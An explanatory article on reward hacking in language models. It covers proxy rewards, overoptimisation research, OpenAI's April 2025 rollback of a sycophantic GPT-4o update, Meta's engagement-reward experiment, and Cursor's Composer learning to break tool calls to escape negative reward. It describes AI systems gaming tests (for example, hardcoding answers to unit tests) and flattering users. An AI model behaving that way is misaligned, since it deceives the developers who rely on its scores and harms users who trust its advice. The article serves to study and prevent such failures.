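# Reward hacking in deployed AI systems, and why measures are hidden and outputs checked by people

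## How a model learns to raise a score without doing the task

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. It arises mostly from reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can rise because the model has become better at the task or because it has learned some other behaviour that happens to score well.

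The older examples come from games and robots. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. That failure affected no one outside a laboratory, but language models brought the same kind of failure into products. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered its users. Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, have passed tests without solving the problem the tests were meant to check.

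### The training loop

A model being trained to write software receives a task and writes a solution, usually several. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then gives each solution a score, called the reward. For code, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the solution on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An update then changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it behaves, so that high-reward solutions become more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The changed model attempts the next batch of tasks, and the process repeats.

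Only the number reaches the update. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the pull on each output in a simplified setting, with one prompt, a finite list of possible outputs and exact calculation of every update. In the plainest version, where the outputs have no features in common, the model's internal score for an output (from which its probability follows) grows at a speed equal to

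current probability × (reward − average reward).

So an output becomes more likely when its reward is above the current average, and its probability rises faster if the model already produces it often. The formula has no term for how the output earned its reward, so a solution that does the task and one that exploits the tests are reinforced equally if they are equally common and score the same.

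A further complication, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, treats as central, is that the model generates each new batch from its own current behaviour. As training changes the model, the grader has to mark outputs less and less like the ones its designers had in mind.

### Why the reward is a proxy

Developers want a coding model to produce working software, but no grader measures that directly, so passing the tests stands in for it. A quantity that is easy to score and stands in for what developers want is called a proxy measure, and practically every reward for a language model is one.

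*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, identifies a weakness in each of the main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people would pick. That prediction becomes the reward. A single number then has to represent everything people care about in an answer, and the features the reward model learns most easily are often superficial, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. When an AI judge replaces the people, the reward fails to reflect whatever the judge overlooks.

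Programmatic checks that score only the final answer can give a lucky guess with an invented derivation as high a score as a sound proof, even though their pass-or-fail results make them look safer. Shang and colleagues add that graders for mathematics sometimes misread how an answer is written, and that unit tests are incomplete by nature. Users will bring inputs that the tests don't cover.

Benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, have the same weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and treats benchmark scores and training rewards as related cases of one measurement problem. In both, selecting for a high score exposes the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure.

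Not every proxy leads to hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single number can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task, and that even a wrong number may do no harm. Adding a constant to the true reward, for example, makes every score wrong but preserves the ranking, so training still goes where it should. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors even help. If a mediocre output is common and the best output is rare, training on the true reward can stall around the mediocre one for a very long time, and a grader that wrongly marks the mediocre output down gets training moving again. Whether errors do harm depends on whether they favour bad outputs that the model can reach.

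### What counts as reward hacking

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Reward hacking is the form this problem takes when a model is trained to meet the target.

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists of names, and the tests contain five lists. If the function compares its input with those five lists and returns a stored answer for each, it gets full marks without sorting anything. This is reward hacking. A real sorting routine that puts accented letters in the wrong place has an ordinary error. When a test catches it, the reward drops and training pushes against the mistake. A function that crashes at once because the model cannot yet program well enough is not reward hacking either, since its low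 score is accurate.

Reward hacking does not imply intent. Wahi notes that the optimising process needs no representation of the grader's weakness, since keeping whatever scores high is enough to make an exploit common. A model may sometimes produce reasoning about its grader, but the definition does not depend on it.

In one case, an honest error is hard to distinguish from reward hacking. If none of the five lists contains an accented letter, the honest error also gets full marks. A single case of that kind is just a gap in the tests. But if the model handled accents properly at first and lost the skill during training because the score didn't reward it, the word "error" no longer fits very well. One output seldom shows which of these happened, and Ulurmak and Kurban insist that a symptom alone does not identify its mechanism.

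Better evidence comes from watching two numbers over time. Wahi's working sign of over-optimisation is a step at which the proxy score rises while an independent measure of the task falls. Hacking can be present without that sign. Wahi recounts a production system in which an automatic revision of a prompt, the standing instructions to a model, raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's favourite vocabulary. The precision with which the system identified defects, its actual job, stayed where it was. Nothing got worse, and the gain was still empty. (Nobody had retrained the model, either: searching over prompts against a flawed grader was enough.)

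### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a model writes solutions to coding tasks. At the start, 30% of them are correct, 10% are hacks and 60% are failures. Correct solutions pass the tests 90% of the time, because a few tests are too strict. Hacks always pass, and failures never do. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by e (about 2.718) to the power of its pass rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

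| Round | Correct | Hacks | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 37% |
| 1 | 46% | 17% | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 58% | 23% | 19% | 75% |
| 4 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 90% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 95% |
| 20 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 97% |

Training looks healthy for the first four rounds, and mostly is. Correct work and hacks both replace failures, the pass rate rises from 37% to about 90%, and true correctness more than doubles. By then few failures remain, and hacks begin to replace correct work. Hacks pass ten percentage points more often than correct work, so each round multiplies the ratio of hacks to correct work by e to the power 0.1, an increase of about 10.5%. Hacks overtake correct work around round 11, and by round 20 correctness has fallen to 29%, slightly below where it began.

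Someone who watches only the pass rate sees it improve at every round. But during its last gain, from 90% to 97%, correctness falls by about 35 points.

Small changes to the set-up alter the outcome considerably. If correct work also passed every time, hacks would have no advantage, and the share of correct solutions would rise to 75% and stay there, with hacks at 25%. If hacks began at one solution in a thousand instead of one in ten, they would still overtake correct work, but only around round 57. This is broadly consistent with Shang and colleagues' result that wrong rewards for initially improbable outputs have a negligible effect on training of a given length. However, that guarantee weakens quickly because the starting probability it requires shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

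*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the multiplication rule, there called exponential reweighting, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. Running more rounds amounts to loosening the penalty. Wahi applies the same rule to five imaginary outputs, two of which are rare, poor and overrated by the grader. The true reward rises from about 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Wahi warns that the rule does not model how a neural network's training unfolds or what it costs. This also applies to the table above, where the rounds do not correspond to any number of real training steps.

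### The rise and fall in experiments

The same hump appears in real language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking what people think of a model's answers throughout training takes an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. The gold model produced 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

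The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Researchers call the stretch beyond the peak over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. With reinforcement learning the gold score followed

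R(d) = d (α − β log d),

and with best-of-n sampling, where the model stays as it is and the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers,

R(d) = d (α − β d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it was a prediction and not only a fit to known data.

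Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model extends the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because the true score would keep rising even though some of the optimisation was wasted on the noise.

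Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. Penalising distance from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this depended on their settings. They were surprised that a larger language model did not over-optimise more, but they compared only two sizes.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment misses any gap between what people approve and what they actually want, because the gold model is not a person. They also thought their models, from the GPT-3 family, were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that the curves might break down for models that could. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so the smoothness of those curves is poor evidence of how current systems will behave.

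Gao and colleagues could find no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues later proposed one, in which the best attainable true gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The law fitted closely when they varied that number from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. That five-hundredfold increase raises the square-root term by only about 40%. The law also implies that the safe distance from the starting model grows only with the logarithm of the data. The tests, however, selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a model by reinforcement learning.

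Refreshing the grader during training gives only limited protection against over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy reward model that predicted an expert model's scores. Each update brought the proxy back into line with the expert, but over-optimisation set in again within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up better.

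Training on a proxy reward does not always improve true performance at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, or from 42 right answers to 28. That sample is small, but a comparison on 320 held-out examples before and after the whole run gives stronger evidence. In that comparison, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Wahi, drawing on earlier theoretical work, lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by recovery. An early rise in performance followed by a fall is common enough to expect, but a developer cannot assume that a rising score means performance is improving,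 even early in the run.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

One remedy for the problem of optimising a flawed proxy would be a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but can never mislead. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. Their definition compares policies. A policy is a complete rule of behaviour, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to every possible output. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

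They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, provided that the robot follows a fixed plan. Any plan that scores higher gains at least one room and gives up at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

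Even this proxy fails if the robot can act at random, as language models do. One policy might always clean just the attic, while another cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, with 1 against an average of 0.9, but it cleans only one room, while the second cleans an average of 1.8.

Once a model may mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward is constant. Take a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both, and choose between them with a weighted coin. Changing the coin's weight moves the expected score on both measures from worst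 to best. Any other policy therefore matches the coin at one weight on the true reward and at one weight on the proxy. If those weights differed, a coin with a weight halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, so the proxy would be hackable. The two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The theorem uses a strict standard, under which a single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive to define reward hacking, and Skalse and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. For a finite list of policies, a safe proxy that ranks them somewhat differently does exist; *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*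 (2026) restates this result with a technical condition missing from the original. The theorem still removes the hope of certifying a simplified reward as safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues advise restricting the available behaviours, limiting the optimisation, and validating the trained model before release.

### Two protections

Validation requires evidence that does not come from the training score, and developers commonly get it in two ways. A hidden measure is a test, answer key or scoring rule that the model, and often its developers, cannot see or train on. In a spot-check, a person reviews a sample of outputs independently of the automatic score. The audit rate is the share of outputs reviewed. In the worked example, a hidden measure would be a second set of tests, kept out of the training loop and run on the model's solutions every few rounds. For a spot-check,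 a programmer might read one solution in fifty and judge whether it solves the task.

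## ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began rolling the update back four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Before the release, OpenAI had run automatic tests and asked staff to try the model by hand. Some of the staff had doubts, but the company released the update because the automatic tests looked good.

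### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Users began to complain almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". More seriously, by OpenAI's own description, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

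OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, which was quick but left the model unchanged. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI published a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April. In it, the company conceded that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It published the detailed account on 2 May.

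Sycophancy continued after the rollback. OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version, known internally as HH, with GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI went back no further than GG because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

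### How one reward weakened another

GPT-4o's training drew on several rewards at once. OpenAI lists the kinds of question behind them: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine such scores is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

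where each r is the score from one source and each w sets how much that source counts. OpenAI has published neither its formula nor its weights, so the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on a reward that predicts thumbs-up clicks. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on clicks, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The frank answer still scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward, but once the weight on clicks passes one third, training pushes the model towards flattery.

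OpenAI says the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that other changes in the update may have contributed along with the button. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The invented example illustrates how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. If two changes each moved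 0.2 of the total weight towards agreeable answers, each would pass when tested alone, but the combined update would fail.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that teams inside OpenAI examined HH and found that its training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. That may well be the largest single cause, but it can hardly be the only one, because GG was already sycophantic, and if the click reward was new in April, it wasn't used to train GG. (It is a little unclear how new the reward was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the clicks this way before, after collecting them for years, while the company's first statement describes them as an ordinary part of its training.) Sycophancy also has a longer history. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts early work by Perez and colleagues,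 who found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Most likely, the click reward strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had.

Clicks favour flattery partly because of who makes them. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He notes that a thumbs-down usually signals frustration, but that it is harder to say who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in it that a paid rater would not have.

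OpenAI never published a comparison that isolates the effect of the click reward. Other companies, including the maker of the coding assistant Cursor, also train on users' reactions, and Meta did publish such a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a Llama model trained for the Meta AI chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on a third reward, which predicted whether a user would leave a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

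| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye, and in one conversation it did so turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Its tone also became more cheerful, and both versions trained for Love asked about half as many follow-up questions.

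The reward model had tested very well beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for Love, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions. It continued to predict these reactions well enough. But only about one message in a thousand received a Love reaction, so the 28% gain meant roughly 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 messages, and achieving it made the chatbot noticeably less helpful.

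### Four checks before release

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a ChatGPT update went through at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Staff who know the Model Spec well spend time talking with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
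| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Small A/B test | A few users get the new version, and OpenAI compares clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work had not become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. Even a bad result might not have stopped the update, because OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the evaluations that could block a release were mostly about misuse.

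The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal finding. The newspaper's sources were mostly describing colleagues' decisions, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so neither account is impartial. In both accounts, testers had doubts and OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

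### Why the A/B test missed the fault

An A/B test gives a new version to one group of users, leaves another group on the old version, and compares the two groups' metrics. If the company assigns users at random, the test shows whether the new version changed the metrics, but not whether the metrics measure anything the company wants.

In April, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give more answers that earn a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up clicks in the A/B test. Flattery that won clicks in training would also win them in the test. Testing on more users would have made OpenAI more confident that people clicked more often, but it wouldn't have shown why. The same problem was easier to see in Meta's experiment, where the version that kept saying goodbye ranked first on Love reactions. Researchers found that fault by reading the outputs and from a helpfulness score based on trained annotators' preferences.

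OpenAI's test also recorded whether users came back, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return to HH daily. But flattery gives users a reason to return, so this was hardly independent evidence. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies which release only what improves their A/B metrics will usually end up optimising for retention.

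Experiments suggest that people like being flattered even when it does them no good. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, with 2,405 participants. Some read about hypothetical conflicts and others discussed a real one from their own lives, with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. A single sycophantic exchange reduced willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict by up to 28%. Participants still preferred the sycophantic models, so selecting a model by their preferences would have meant selecting the worse adviser.

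Users liked HH in the test, so the complaints after release are puzzling, and nobody has published an explanation. An average can rise while a minority strongly objects, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users. It may also have mattered that people in the test saw only their own conversations. After release, users could compare screenshots and see that many other people had received similar compliments, which could have made the compliments harder to believe.

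The expert testers were closer to that second position. They judged answers against the Model Spec and had no business plan of their own at stake. Someone who tries dozens of ordinary ideas on a model will notice if it calls them all brilliant. Testers could also object to problems that no metric yet measured.

Social media companies met a version of this problem earlier, when they ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent lingering. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking with 806 users in February 2023. They showed each user the first ten tweets the ranking chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranking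 kept people on the platform for longer. Yet users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) and rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Asking people what they want had a drawback too. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes, hostility fell mainly because tweets attacking the user's own side dropped out. The parallel with ChatGPT is inexact, because a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement and lingering on a tweet is not, though the user makes that judgement on the spot and often has no way of knowing whether the answer was any good.

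### When testers should outweigh the numbers

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automatic evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He writes that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that a company with something like a hundred favourable measurements will find it risky to act on an impression. The testers were right in April 2025, but OpenAI has not published how often they disliked a model that turned out to be fine. Testers can also miss problems. Neither account mentions any objection to GG before its release in March.

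As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault of behaviour, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 40 faulty updates and 190 sound ones. If the company cancelled every update its testers objected to, only about 17% of the cancelled updates would be faulty.

Still, 17% is more than three times the original 5%, and a good A/B result doesn't lower it if flattering models pass the test as often as sound ones. Numbers should count against a tester's impression only if they would have been different had the tester been right. The flattery would have barely changed GPT-4o's mathematics scores, and it would have raised the thumbs-up rate.

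Launching the update also risked much more harm than delaying it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot be traced to an update that lasted a few days, but they suggest that sycophancy in such a widely used product can do serious harm. Taking the testers seriously would have meant only a short delay. OpenAI describes its decision as a choice between withholding the update and launching it. It could also have spent a few days measuring what the testers had complained about, for instance by showing the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and comparing how often each one praised them. If the new version had done no worse, the objection would have been much weaker.

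One tester's impression is weak evidence. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), people who scored conversations for sycophancy agreed only moderately, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It therefore matters whether one person or several independently felt that HH was off, but OpenAI says only that "some" did.

### What OpenAI promised, and what later tests found

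In its account of 2 May, OpenAI undertook to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
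- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first statement had added that OpenAI would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities. The promise about blocking launches is the one that addresses April most directly, because the testers' doubts had reached the people making the decision and no rule obliged them to act. (OpenAI has since held back a release over a model's behaviour.)

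In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the standard model's answers contained 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying ones. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to look for sycophancy itself, which was a change of method. The comparison is with a later GPT-4o, so it does not show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

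OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The card does not say that a separate grader produced the published results. If the same grader was used for both, part of the improvement may consist of answers that suit that grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, says that less blatant flattery is an improvement for now but raises the concern that such training will eventually leave flattery that users don't notice. The figures from live traffic ease this concern, though only somewhat, because the prompts were not chosen in advance.

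OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a further update, launched on 3 October 2025, and introduces a new evaluation set for emotional reliance, one of the subjects missing from the release process in May. More than 170 mental health experts had worked on the model's responses to distress, and OpenAI says this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. But OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

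Researchers outside OpenAI still find a lot of sycophancy. The *Science* study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. These figures are averages across all 11 models, so they don't show how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4o.

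Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models in longer conversations. A simulated user sent five messages pressing for a particular answer, adapting to the model's replies. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, gave in at least once in 27.4% of 390 scenarios. Rates across the eight models tested ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%. The researchers had picked scenarios partly because another model failed them, so these are not rates for everyday use. Of the failures their judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. Many sycophancy tests stop after one exchange and would have missed those failures.

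Instructing GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first reduced its sycophancy failures to 3.1%. But it also made the model more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings, or to override their choices. The model did so in 15.5% of a separate set of 110 scenarios, up from 0.9%. A test that measured only sycophancy would have shown a clear success. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and firmness, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules. They advise against using their automatic judge as a reward, because it too is only a proxy.

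## Cursor's coding assistant, trained on its users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Its maker, also called Cursor, trains its own model, Composer, partly on how users respond to the code it writes. In March 2026 the company said it could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. It also described two reward hacks in which Composer had scored better by avoiding work.

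Composer 2 came out in the same month. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Cursor also trains the model on real users' reactions.

### The five-hour loop

Cursor first trained on users' reactions with Tab, its autocomplete feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Shomil Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

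0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Taken together (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), the figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

Composer does larger jobs. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, and one request can lead to dozens of such steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop that works as follows:

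1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and records how they respond.
2. It turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from those sessions into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the updated model through a set of tests, including CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

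Cursor trains the assistant on users' reactions because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. Using those reactions quickly also matters, because reactions to an old version are a poorer guide to changing the new one. Jackson and colleagues add that training on out-of-date reactions makes over-optimisation more likely.

Two of the engineers involved discussed the method's limits in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a user's request produces only one attempt. The signal is therefore noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions. A failed experiment also wastes a real person's time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, pointed out that a bad model gets no feedback because people won't use it, so real-time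 training can only improve a model that is already good.

Cassano said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. The company has not published the full reward, but it has published the results of an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller changes are.

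### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. A call is invalid if, for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from its training data, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

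Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" this trick and used it deliberately. The behaviour could also develop without a plan. The model might occasionally make an invalid call by accident. On hard tasks its valid attempts mostly fail, and each failure makes them a little less likely. Training does not discourage invalid calls in the same way, because sessions containing them are left out. Invalid calls therefore become more likely on hard tasks as valid attempts become less likely.

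Cursor has not published its reward values, so suppose that success scores +1, failure scores −1 and a discarded session counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, a valid attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The expected score, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half, so on those tasks the model does better by breaking the call. If Cursor scores broken calls −1 instead, breaking a call no longer helps, because 2p − 1 is never lower than −1.

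For example, suppose users bring 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard. The model has a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 20% chance of solving each hard one.

| Behaviour | Solved | Failed | Broken calls | Total reward if broken calls count as 0 | Total reward if they score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every task | 62 | 38 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Breaks the call on hard tasks | 54 | 6 | 40 | 48 | 8 |

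When some sessions are discarded, the hack doubles the total reward. Anyone who looked only at the remaining sessions would see the success rate rise from 62% to 90%, though the model now solves eight fewer tasks.

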